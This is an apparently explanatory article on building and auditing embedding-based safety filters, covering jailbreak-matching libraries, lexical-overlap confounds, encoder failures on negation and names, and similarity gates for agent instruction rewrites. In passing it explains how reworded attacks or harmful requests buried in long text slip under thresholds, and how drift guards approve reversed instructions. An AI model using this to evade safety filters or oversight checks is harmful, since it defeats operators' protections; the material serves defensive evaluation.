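# Shared Words Mistaken for Shared Meaning: Building and Auditing Embedding-Based Safety Filters

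## How embedding-based safety filters work, and how shared words mislead them

An embedding-based safety filter screens text by turning it into a list of numbers and comparing that list with those of other texts. Companies use these filters to stop requests to chatbots for dangerous help, and social platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. The method relies on texts with similar numbers having similar meanings. This is true often enough to be useful, but there are regular exceptions. Two texts can have similar numbers when they share words and little else, and very different numbers when they express the same idea in different words. A filter can therefore block a programmer's question about killing a process and allow a harmful request phrased in an unexpected way.

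### From text to a similarity score

The conversion starts with tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. An encoder, the model that does the conversion, runs the tokens through a neural network. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, describes the steps. The network produces one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per token, and each vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "kill" gets a different vector beside "process" than beside "person". The encoder then pools the token vectors into one, commonly by averaging:

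$$\mathbf{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. The result, $\mathbf{e}$, is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. The list is the same length for a six-word question as for a long paragraph. The small encoder bge-small-en-v1.5, for instance, always produces 384 numbers.

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, most filters compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

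$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only direction matters. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1, and builders read a higher score as greater similarity of meaning. A similarity threshold is the fixed score at or above which a system treats two texts as a match.

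The cosine compares the directions of two vectors. What those directions represent depends on how the encoder was trained, so the cosine does not always measure similarity in meaning. Baidya gives the example of an encoder trained to place paraphrases together, which will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words.

### Four uses of embeddings in a filter

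Matching against known attacks is the most direct use. The attacks are often jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get a model past its safety rules. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the routine: collect attacks from public repositories and test exercises, embed and store them, embed each incoming prompt with the same encoder, and flag it if it scores above a threshold against the store. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built such a filter from 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. The score of a new prompt $x$, with embedding $f(x)$, is its highest similarity to any stored embedding $c$ in the library $C$:

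$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C}\; \cos(f(x), c)$$

The filter blocks the prompt when $s(x)$ reaches the threshold, which they set at 0.66 when they wanted a single value for every language. One close neighbour in the library is enough to block a prompt, so each attack that a builder adds raises both the chance of catching a variant and the chance of blocking a harmless prompt.

A builder can instead train a classifier on embeddings, so the filter doesn't have to store the examples. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) embedded prompts labeled harmful or harmless and trained seven kinds of small classifier on the embeddings. The simplest, logistic regression, learns one weight for each of the 384 numbers in an embedding. It adds up the weighted numbers and a constant to get a score $z$, then converts $z$ into a probability of harm, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The filter blocks a prompt if this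 probability is 0.25 or more.

Retrieval-based filters keep the examples and use them as precedents. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, then gives all four to a language model, which uses them to classify the new prompt. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu that makes this final decision without a language model. It finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000, and each case counts as a vote for its label if its similarity to the new post clears a threshold stored with that case. If no case qualifies, a human reviews the post.

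Builders remove duplicates earlier, while preparing the data. They compare training examples with one another and delete one of any pair whose similarity score is too high. They then check training data against test data in the same way, so that a good test result cannot come from memorised items. Some tools do this with embeddings, and others count shared words. Ahmed and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way of estimating word overlap, to cut one of their sources from 1,000 jailbreak prompts to 968.

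### Why builders accept the risk

The obvious alternative is a cross-encoder, a model that takes two texts together and judges the pair, but it is slow when there are many pairs. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares how long the two methods take to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process 49,995,000 pairs, which took about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. Embedding all 10,000 sentences took about 5 seconds, and computing the cosines took about another 0.01 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten these times but not reduce the number of pairs. To check one prompt against Alanova's library, a cross-encoder would need 13,811 passes, while an encoder needs one.

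Embedding-based filters can also be faster than asking a language model whether a prompt is safe. The fastest version of Reflex-Guard took 37.6 milliseconds per prompt, while Ahmed and colleagues report 255 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The 37.6 figure is a sum of component times. Measured end to end, the same version averaged 54.9 milliseconds, and the slowest one percent of prompts took about 285 or longer. The filter is still much faster on average, and it runs locally, so no prompt has to leave the company's machines.

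Updating is the other attraction. When a new kind of attack appears, an operator can add examples to a library and leave the encoder alone. Chen and colleagues put the delay at minutes to hours, against several days to weeks for retraining a model. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), from engineers at TikTok, describes a production system that serves as a quick fix for new harmful trends in just this way. It also suits rules that change. In the data of Lu and colleagues, a change of policy altered the correct label of 10,000 posts out of 50,000, and their answer is to relabel cases in the library. (They did first train a model on 100,000 annotated posts to extract the relevant content. What they avoid is training it again.)

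Encoding each text separately is fast, but it can make the comparison less accurate because the encoder compresses each text without access to the other. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and can compare them word by word. When Reimers and Gurevych scored the similarity of arguments on a topic absent from training, separate embeddings fell about 7 points behind the cross-encoder in rank correlation with human ratings. If two prompts differ in a single word, a filter can tell them apart only if that word changes the vector enough, and the vector also has to summarise the rest of the sentence.

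### Lexical overlap and the lexical confound

Lexical overlap is the share of words or tokens that two texts have in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words in both texts by the number of distinct words in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The questions "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share five of their eight distinct words (*how*, *do*, *I*, *kill* and *a*), so the index is 5/8, or 0.63. The Python question and "What command stops a running script?" share only *a* out of twelve distinct words, so the index is 0.08. Yet a programmer could ask either the Python question or the script question about the same stuck program, while the question about killing a person has nothing to do with software.

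*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats a Jaccard index below 0.3 as low and one from 0.3 up to 0.7 as moderate. It uses these ranges to rate the overlap between each test prompt and its closest training prompt, to check whether a good test result reflects more than familiar wording. It also measures overlap in two-word sequences. Measured that way, the two "kill" questions still score 0.57, and the Python question and its near-paraphrase score zero.

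Shared words pull embeddings together, but an encoder does much more than count words, and a good one may well rank these three questions correctly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that training an encoder for similarity of meaning weakens this pull without removing it. One possible explanation is the training data. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the search datasets used to train many encoders reward literal overlap between a query and the right document.

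A lexical confound occurs when shared words influence a score meant to measure meaning or harm. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses the term for a related effect inside nine language models, where sharing a word form raised similarity more than sharing a meaning did. But a slur or a coded phrase may be exactly what makes a post a violation. Lu and colleagues keep six to eight suspicious passages of the original text in what they embed, because a summary could drop the words that determine severity. Wording misleads a filter when harmless text uses the same words as harmful text, or when harmful text uses different ones.

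Two sentences can be similar or different in meaning and can share many words or few, which gives four kinds of pair. Each example below is paired with "How do I kill a Python process?", and the pair's Jaccard index is in brackets.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Same or close meaning** | "How do I kill the Python process?" (0.75) | "What command stops a running script?" (0.08) |
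| **Different meaning** | "How do I kill a person?" (0.63) | "Which bread needs no yeast?" (0) |

The near-copy and the bread question are easy because word overlap and meaning agree. A program that only counted shared words would get both right, so a test made up of such pairs cannot show whether an encoder captures meaning. A lexical confound produces errors in the other two cells, and the error takes a different form in each use.

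| Use | Different meaning, high overlap | Same meaning, low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known attacks | The filter blocks a harmless prompt worded like a stored attack | A reworded attack scores below the threshold and passes |
| Classifying embeddings | A harmless prompt with alarming words lands on the harmful side | A harmful request in fresh words lands on the harmless side |
| Retrieving similar cases | A case about something else comes back as a precedent | The relevant case stays out of the results or misses its threshold |
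| Removing duplicates | The tool deletes an example that differs by one decisive word | Rewordings survive, and a test item can remain in the training data in another form |

The damage from a bad match depends on how the filter uses it. In Class-RAG, the language model can, at least in principle, disregard an irrelevant example, but in a vote among precedents, an irrelevant case that clears its threshold counts as much as a relevant one.

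Errors in duplicate removal are the hardest to notice, because no user gets a refusal to complain about. They are also more likely in long texts. Suppose two prompts each contain 40 distinct words and differ in only one, and that word makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. They share 39 of the 41 distinct words across both prompts, a Jaccard index of 0.95. Ahmed and colleagues set their duplicate threshold at 0.85, and a word-level comparison at that setting would delete one of the two prompts, removing the contrast that could teach the classifier which word matters.

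### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the pair of rates at a fixed threshold the operating point.

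A third figure, AUROC (called AUC in some papers), summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that scores items at random gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one that ranks every harmless item above every harmful one gets 0.

Most traffic is harmless, so even a filter with a small FPR can flag far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. The logistic regression in Reflex-Guard has a TPR of 94.7% and an FPR of 5.4%, or about one harmless prompt in twenty. Suppose a filter with those rates screens a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. It would catch 947 of the harmful prompts and flag about 54,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Even with an FPR of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 harmless prompts.

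Production systems can refuse far fewer harmless prompts than that. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its safeguards refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be about 500 of the same million prompts. That system uses the model's internal activations as well as text, so the figure is a benchmark for what operators want but isn't evidence about embeddings. The strict limit applies only to the stage that refuses the user, so the system's first stage, which uses little compute, can raise more false alarms because a flag there only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier.

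Researchers therefore often report "TPR at 1% FPR". They set the threshold so that the filter flags at most 1% of harmless items, then measure the share of harmful items it still catches. This share can be far lower than the AUROC suggests. On English prompts from the same dataset as their library, Alanova and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.829 but a TPR of only 25.6% at the 1% limit. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models (2025)*, which covers models that accept images as well as text, reports TPRs close to zero at that limit for most of the earlier detectors it compared, because many attacks received scores similar to those of safe inputs.

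A filter can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false positive rate. If 5% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 95% score below every harmful prompt, the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch one attack also flags that 5%, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

Harmless prompts with alarming words are likely to fall in that top-scoring group, which is why auditors keep special test sets of them. Even if only one harmless prompt in fifty uses such words, a filter that flags them all has an FPR of at least 2% from those prompts alone. The operator can only get back under 1% by raising the threshold, and the filter then starts to miss the lowest-scoring attacks it used to catch, including reworded ones.

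## Choosing an encoder: how strongly current models respond to shared words

In controlled tests of dozens of encoders, all of them responded to shared words to some degree. How much depends on the encoder and on what differs between the two texts being compared. Current encoders have little trouble when one person's name replaces another in a short factual prompt, but they often fail when "open" becomes "closed" or when two people in a sentence trade places. Hardly any of these tests used harmful prompts. They used image captions, encyclopedia facts, stories and poems, so a builder can learn from the results which mistakes to look for, but not how often a particular filter will make them.

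### Where the response to wording comes from

Many recent encoders start out as language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Names and vivid adjectives are efficient clues for that task. Once "Madrid" has appeared, related words become more likely, whether the sentence is about moving there or leaving. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the vectors inside the model keep this dependence on surface cues because later training adjusts an existing structure. In their tests, models further trained to follow instructions scored much like their pretrained-only versions through the first half of their layers, and scored higher only in later layers.

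Pooling then dilutes small differences. If two texts of $n$ tokens differ in a single word, their averaged embeddings differ by

$$\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{e}' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}'_i)$$

If replacing one word in a 40-token prompt changed only that word's vector, the averaged embedding would move by one fortieth of that change. In practice, the new word also changes the vectors around it, so the shift is usually larger, but averaging still gives no extra weight to the word that matters. Using the last token's vector instead, a common alternative, doesn't solve the problem, and averaging generally did better in the pretrained and instruction-tuned models that Rizwan and colleagues tested.

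Contrastive training is the stage that should teach meaning. Each training example pairs a text $q$ with a text $d^+$ that belongs with it, such as a question and a passage that answers it. It also includes negatives $d_1,\dots,d_m$, texts that do not belong with $q$. A standard loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\cos(q,d_j)/\tau}}$$

The letters stand for the embeddings of the texts, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. Training lowers $L$ by raising the similarity of the matching pair relative to the others. To avoid choosing negatives by hand, builders often use the other passages in the same batch, which are nearly always about something else.

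A program that only counts words can then bring the loss close to zero. Suppose the Jaccard index replaces the cosine and $\tau$ is 0.02. The question "How do I kill a Python process?" and the passage "You can kill a Python process from the terminal" share four of twelve distinct words, which gives an index of 0.33. If the batch also holds 255 unrelated passages that each score 0.05 against the question, through words like *a* and *do*, the loss is about 0.0002, so training has almost nothing left to correct. A program that scores every passage the same has a loss of 5.5.

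Adding one more negative, "You cannot kill a Python process from the terminal", raises the loss to 0.69. This passage also shares four of twelve words with the question, so the word counter gives it the same score as the right answer. It affects the loss far more than the other 255 together. Such a lookalike is called a hard negative, and adding them deliberately is one way to teach an encoder negation.

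Real batches also contain matching pairs with few words in common, and those push an encoder to do more than match words. But in much of the usual training data, matching pairs share many words. Sun and colleagues point out that SimCSE, a popular method that needs no labels, makes a matching pair by passing the same sentence through the network twice with random noise, so the two "texts" share every word.

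Contriever, an encoder for search, shows the effects of easy negatives. It was trained to treat two segments of the same document as a matching pair and other texts in the batch as negatives. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared the scores it gave to two versions of a passage, one containing the answer to a question and one that only named the right subject. On average, Contriever scored the version with the answer lower. Encoders trained on labelled pairs of questions and relevant passages did better.

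### Paraphrases against lookalikes

Rizwan and colleagues built a test in which wording and meaning conflict. Each item is a triplet of an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ that keeps its meaning, and a distractor $d$ that keeps many of its words but changes the meaning. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." Its distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake," uses exactly the same words, so its Jaccard index with the anchor is 1. The paraphrase, in which the child looks at the cupcake while holding the spoon, has an index of about 0.55.

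The researchers scaled every embedding to length 1 and measured the straight-line distance $D$ between embeddings, which ranks pairs in the same order as the cosine does. The success rate at layer $\ell$ of a model, over a set $T$ of triplets, is

$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in T}\mathbb{1}\left[D_\ell(a,p) < \min\{D_\ell(a,d),\,D_\ell(p,d)\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, and 0 otherwise. If the distances were random, it would equal 1 a third of the time.

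The triplets came from two collections, CounterFact and SugarCrepe++. CounterFact's distractors put a different person or place into a short factual prompt, and 5,000 prompts yielded 125,000 triplets. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 image captions, with distractors that replace or swap objects, attributes such as colour, or relations such as *inside* and *outside*. The models were Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and two recent encoders trained for similarity of meaning, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. These two are very large for encoders, with about 8 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

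Both encoders separated the CounterFact triplets almost perfectly. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. This is a problem for a safety filter, because a message in which a man threatens his neighbour differs only in relation from one in which the neighbour threatens him.

The CounterFact result is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In the researchers' printed example, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor and the distractor shares only two, so counting shared words would have given the right answer.

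Any layer of a network can supply the embedding, so Rizwan and colleagues scored every layer. With averaged vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in the upper ones. With last-token vectors, it stayed flat or rose slowly across the middle layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors with any reliability, and even they still failed often on the captions.

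The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to recover each token from its vector. Recovery was easiest in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, yet the triplet failures peaked in the middle. They suggest that the network suppresses the surface form there before it has organised the meaning. Scores on several standard embedding tasks also fell at about that depth. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the final one, so a builder who takes embeddings from a general language model has reason to try several late layers.

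Tools that use such vectors also depend on wording. BERTScore grades a summary by comparing token vectors instead of the words themselves. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on documents, each paired with a correct summary and a decoy that was full of matching words but summarised nothing. The decoy scored at least as high as the summary for 64% of the documents.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured how often encoders fail on individual kinds of edit. Their software parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element of the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. A separate model discards any new sentence that does not clearly contradict the original. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in all but one or two, although roughly 40% of the new sentences read less fluently than their originals.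 The researchers tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 triplets, each made up of an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an edited sentence. They counted an error whenever the edited sentence scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did.

| Edit | Example, starting from "The big snake bites the tiger" | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | 31.0% |
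| Negation | The big snake does not bite the tiger | 29.2% |
| Exchange of roles | The tiger bites the big snake | 20.8% |
| Removal of a detail | The big snake bites | 10.3% |
| More general word | The big animal bites the tiger | 8.7% |

Encoders made the most errors on the two edits that most often reverse a statement's meaning. A filter that has to tell "how to disable a bomb" from "how to enable a bomb" would depend on the contrast that encoders represent least reliably.

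*Sentence Smith* also shows how much an encoder's score depends on the paraphrases used. The triplets came from two collections of paraphrases, one with high word overlap (averaging 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and one with low overlap (0.4), with the same kinds of edits in both. Google's multilingual encoder LaBSE scored 0.97 on the first collection and 0.54 on the second, on a scale that combines triplet accuracy with AUROC. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The collections differ in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole drop, but an encoder unaffected by wording should not lose this much when the paraphrases become freer.

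### Names, numbers and length

Sensitivity to names helps an encoder separate factual prompts, but it is a fault when the names don't matter. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) gives an example with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second uses different words to describe Jelani doing the same. In the third, Alejandro tracks the bird down and eats it. Of 19 encoders, 18 scored the first story as more similar to the third than to the second.

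Manchanda and Shivaswamy then wrote 50 triplets of paragraphs on this pattern and measured how well each encoder ranked pairs with the same meaning above pairs with the same names. The AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.28 for 18 of the 19 encoders, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and 0.58 for Google's Gemini encoder. When all the paragraphs in a triplet used the same names, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, so the embeddings did reflect the difference in meaning, but the names had a larger effect in the first test. The low scores are a worst case because they designed every triplet to set names against meaning.

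Using a language model to delete the names raised the scores to between 0.80 and 1.00. But a safety filter cannot always discard names, because a name may identify a drug or the target of a threat.

In another experiment, they changed only the names of people and countries in film plot summaries. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same plot ranged from 0.68 for one encoder to 0.95 for another. The second encoder is not necessarily better, because some encoders give almost everything a high score. Gte-large, a close relative of the second encoder, gave the mismatched pair of bird stories 0.97 and the matched pair 0.93. A threshold that works with one encoder is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for another.

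Fayyaz and colleagues found related faults in encoders for search. For each suspected bias, they assembled 250 questions, each with two versions of a document that differed in one respect. To test literal matching, they used the short form of a name in the question, such as "US", and either the same form or a longer one, such as "United States", in the document. Documents with the exact match scored higher on average. The t-statistic, which divides the average gap by its standard error, was 14.4 for a version of Contriever further trained on search data and 16.6 for another encoder, Dragon+, where 1.97 would be statistically significant. With 250 questions, the average gap was therefore about as large as the typical variation in the gap from one question to the next.

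A sentence containing the answer also scored higher alone than when the rest of its article followed it. At a given length, each extra mention of the subject's name tended to raise a document's score. An answer at the start of a document scored higher than the same answer at the end.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. One short document repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other document contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The eight systems they tested scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. ReasonIR-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, did best, followed by ColBERT at 7.6%, which keeps a separate vector for every token instead of pooling them. They also added a false answer to the short document, and five of six encoders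 scored it higher than the document with the correct answer for all 250 questions.

This is a severe test, and most of the lower-scoring document really was about something else. Such pairs would be rare in ordinary search, but they may not be in a safety filter, because writers can choose how to structure their text. A harmful request in the middle of a long, innocent passage resembles the lower-scoring document, while a short, harmless question that repeats the name of a dangerous substance resembles the higher-scoring one.

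Numbers matter less, but some rules depend on them, such as those about doses or ages. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) compared 24 encoders' similarity scores for 100 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 with how close the numbers are in value and with how few edits turn the digits of one into those of the other. For 19 encoders, the scores followed the written form more closely than the value. For Google's embeddinggemma-300m, the rank correlation was 0.52 with the written form and 0.03 with the value. Two of the most downloaded encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

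The embedding might still contain the information even if the cosine doesn't reflect it. To check this, Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict the physical distance between two measurements from the differences between their embeddings. On held-out measurements, the average rank correlation with the true distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. A simple classifier on top of the embeddings would probably not recover what the cosine misses, though a more complex one might.

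### Whether stronger encoders depend less on shared words

These tests also give good evidence that embeddings capture meaning. With names held constant, every encoder that Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested did well above chance at ranking paraphrases. Even on negation, *Sentence Smith* found that the true paraphrase scored as more similar to the original about 70% of the time than an edited sentence built to look more like it. Builders can reasonably hope the problem will shrink as encoders improve.

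The most direct evidence for this comes from *What the Query Remembers*, a study of search in classical Arabic poetry by Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026). They compared nine encoders with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They indexed each poem twice, once by its verses and once by plain prose explanations of the verses, and measured how well the change in word overlap predicted the change in search results. The rank correlation was 0.61 for BM25, 0.37 for LaBSE, 0.30 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 0.17 for the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

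Among the nine encoders, those that found more poems from the original verses tended to have results less strongly linked to word overlap, with a rank correlation of about −0.73. This correlation is strong but is based on only nine encoders. Some of it may also be an artefact, because an encoder that already finds most poems has less room for its results to change.

Another measurement in the same study is less encouraging. Zouak and colleagues split 244 queries by whether they quoted at least three consecutive words of the poem. BM25 put the right poem in its top five results for every query that quoted and for 62% of those that did not. Qwen3-Embedding-8B dropped from 86% to 65%, a significantly smaller loss than BM25's, and the small model in the same family dropped from 70% to 48%. The larger model did better on both kinds of query, but both models lost about 22 points when the query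 did not quote. No encoder's loss differed significantly from the 8B model's.

Queries that quote the poem might simply be easier, so the researchers also added its opening half-verse to queries without a quotation. This raised BM25's success by 38 points, the small Qwen model's by 33 and the large one's by 23. The larger encoder depended less on exact wording in this test, though 23 points is still a large gain from adding half a line of verse.

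*Sentence Smith* offers only weak evidence that larger encoders handle negation better. The overall winner, sentence-t5-large, is one of the larger encoders in the comparison and did well on every kind of edit. But gtr-t5-large, which starts from the same T5 language model at the same size, came 18th of 29, so the gap must come from the later training. Results on numbers don't show a benefit from size either. On Opitz and Michail's benchmark of physical measurements, the Qwen encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 38, 40 and 37 out of 100, while LaBSE, a much older model, scored 45.

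A larger encoder is therefore a reasonable first candidate. It may well rely less on wording overall, but it can still fail on the particular contrast a safety rule depends on.

### What to check before adopting an encoder

One quick check needs no labelled data. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, insert "not" at random places in a set of sentences, do the same with an article such as "the", and compare how far each insertion moves the embedding. "Not" should move it further. With a Dutch encoder and short descriptions of job skills, the two distributions of similarity scores overlapped by only 2%. With FastText, an older method, the article moved the embedding more than "not" did, which is enough to rule FastText out for most safety work.

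This check is a low bar. Random insertion produces some odd sentences, and even when "not" moves an embedding further than "the" does, the negated sentence can still score closer to the original than a paraphrase does. Only triplets can reveal that problem. A builder can write a few hundred from the filter's own domain, each with a real prompt, a free rewording, and a lookalike that differs in one decisive respect. It helps to run the Jaccard index over them first and drop any triplet that word overlap alone ranks correctly.

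The evaluation should report results separately for each kind of change. In *Sentence Smith*, the error rate for antonyms was more than three times that for general words, and an average over the two would have hidden the difference. The test set should include changes to names and numbers if the filter's rules depend on them, and some triplets should place the decisive sentence inside a long text.

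The test also has to use the deployed filter's settings, including the pooling method, the layer and any instruction placed before the text. When Rizwan and colleagues varied that instruction for one model, the pattern of success across layers hardly changed with averaged vectors (a correlation of 0.99) but changed more with last-token vectors (0.78). An encoder that orders its triplets well still needs a threshold, and setting one requires a separate audit that varies meaning and word overlap independently.

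Many builders skip all this and take an encoder from the top of a public leaderboard. The best-known leaderboard ranks encoders by the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of tasks such as search, classification and clustering. For the encoders in *Sentence Smith*, the MTEB ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking by sensitivity to edits. The encoder ranked highest on MTEB, cde-small-v1, came about twentieth of 29 in sensitivity to edits. Dragon+ also did well on a standard search benchmark, where it placed 74% of the relevant passages in its top ten and was among the best in Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison. But when the biases were combined, it chose the document with the answer in 1.2% of cases.

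An encoder that responds strongly to shared words can still have a high benchmark average, because many benchmark tasks reward recognising the topic, and shared words are a good guide to topic. Sun and colleagues found that leading encoders far outperformed a word-count baseline on MTEB's classification tasks, but did only slightly better than it on seven datasets covering implied meaning, the speaker's stance and social or political signals. Threats and coded abuse often depend on implied meaning.

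Even a benchmark for the right task can mislead if its queries differ from the filter's traffic. In the study of Arabic poetry, BM25 ranked first of ten systems when users half-remembered a poem and often quoted it, but last on the same poems when users named only a theme. A filter that looks for copies of known attacks somewhat resembles the first case, and one that must recognise a harmful aim in new words is closer to the second.

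## Testing a similarity threshold with matched pairs

An agent system, in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, may rewrite its own instructions as it works. An automated check can then compare the new version with the old to confirm that the meaning is the same. Such checks commonly embed both texts and pass them if their cosine similarity reaches a fixed cutoff. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited this design and found that common cutoffs separated faithful rewordings from reversals of meaning barely better than chance. The audit also showed that an ordinary test set can make a capable encoder appear to perform worse than chance. A fair test needs pairs of texts in which meaning and wording vary independently.

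### Cutoffs in current software

LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building applications around language models. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* grades an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* drops documents that repeat others. GPTCache saves money by reusing an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Frias looked at the defaults of checks like these and at a drift guard, which checks rewritten instructions in one production agent system.

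| Component | Cosine cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard | 0.60 | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? |
| LlamaIndex | 0.80 | Is this answer correct? |
| GPTCache | 0.80 | Can this question reuse an old answer? |
| LangChain | 0.95 | Is this document a repeat? |

Frias found 36 candidates in a keyword search for similar code and read 11 of them. Nine of the 11 applied a cutoff to cosine similarity, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. These counts show that the design is in use, but they don't measure how common it is.

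In an example from LlamaIndex's documentation, the wrong answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue" and passes the example's cutoff of 0.6. It would also have passed at the default of 0.8. In another example, a correct answer, that the sky is typically blue, scores only 0.875 against a longer reference, though the two examples use different encoder settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The documentation does warn that a high score does not make an answer correct.

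The effect of a default threshold also depends on the encoder. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of queries have an average cosine of about 0 under the encoder MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 under gte-base. The study used a cutoff of 0.55 with MiniLM but raised it to 0.85 with gte-base, because 0.55 would have matched nearly any two queries. The direction of a setting is also worth testing. The comments in GPTCache's code describe 0 as allowing no matches and 1 as allowing all of them, which is the reverse of how a minimum similarity works.

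### Why an ordinary test set misleads

Someone testing such a check will probably write some reversals and some faithful rewordings. People usually reverse an instruction by inserting "not" or swapping one word, but they restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's texts, the natural reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatement had about 0.06. The resulting test set contains only opposites in nearly the same words and agreements in different words.

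Suppose an encoder gives these cosines to four variants of one instruction:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| **Opposite meaning** | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Here, AUROC is the chance that a same-meaning pair scores above an opposite-meaning pair. The natural test set compares a same-meaning pair with distant wording, which scores 0.70, to an opposite-meaning pair with close wording, which scores 0.95. The same-meaning pair scores lower, so the AUROC is 0 and the encoder appears to rank meaning exactly backwards. Comparing pairs with the same level of word overlap reverses the result. The same-meaning pair then scores higher whether the wording is close (0.97 against 0.95) or distant (0.70 against 0.65), so the AUROC is 1 in both cases.

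A test set can also make an encoder look better than it is. If the same-meaning pairs use similar wording and the opposite-meaning pairs use different wording, the test compares 0.97 with 0.65 and gives an AUROC of 1. Simply counting shared words would give the same result. Pooling all four variants gives 0.75, because the same-meaning pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, but that figure doesn't show that wording caused the one failure.

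*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses the same four-way design to separate word form from word sense inside language models, and it summarises the result in a ratio that carries over to this example:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{close, opposite}} - s_{\text{distant, same}}}{s_{\text{close, same}} - s_{\text{distant, opposite}}} = \frac{0.95-0.70}{0.97-0.65} \approx 0.78$$

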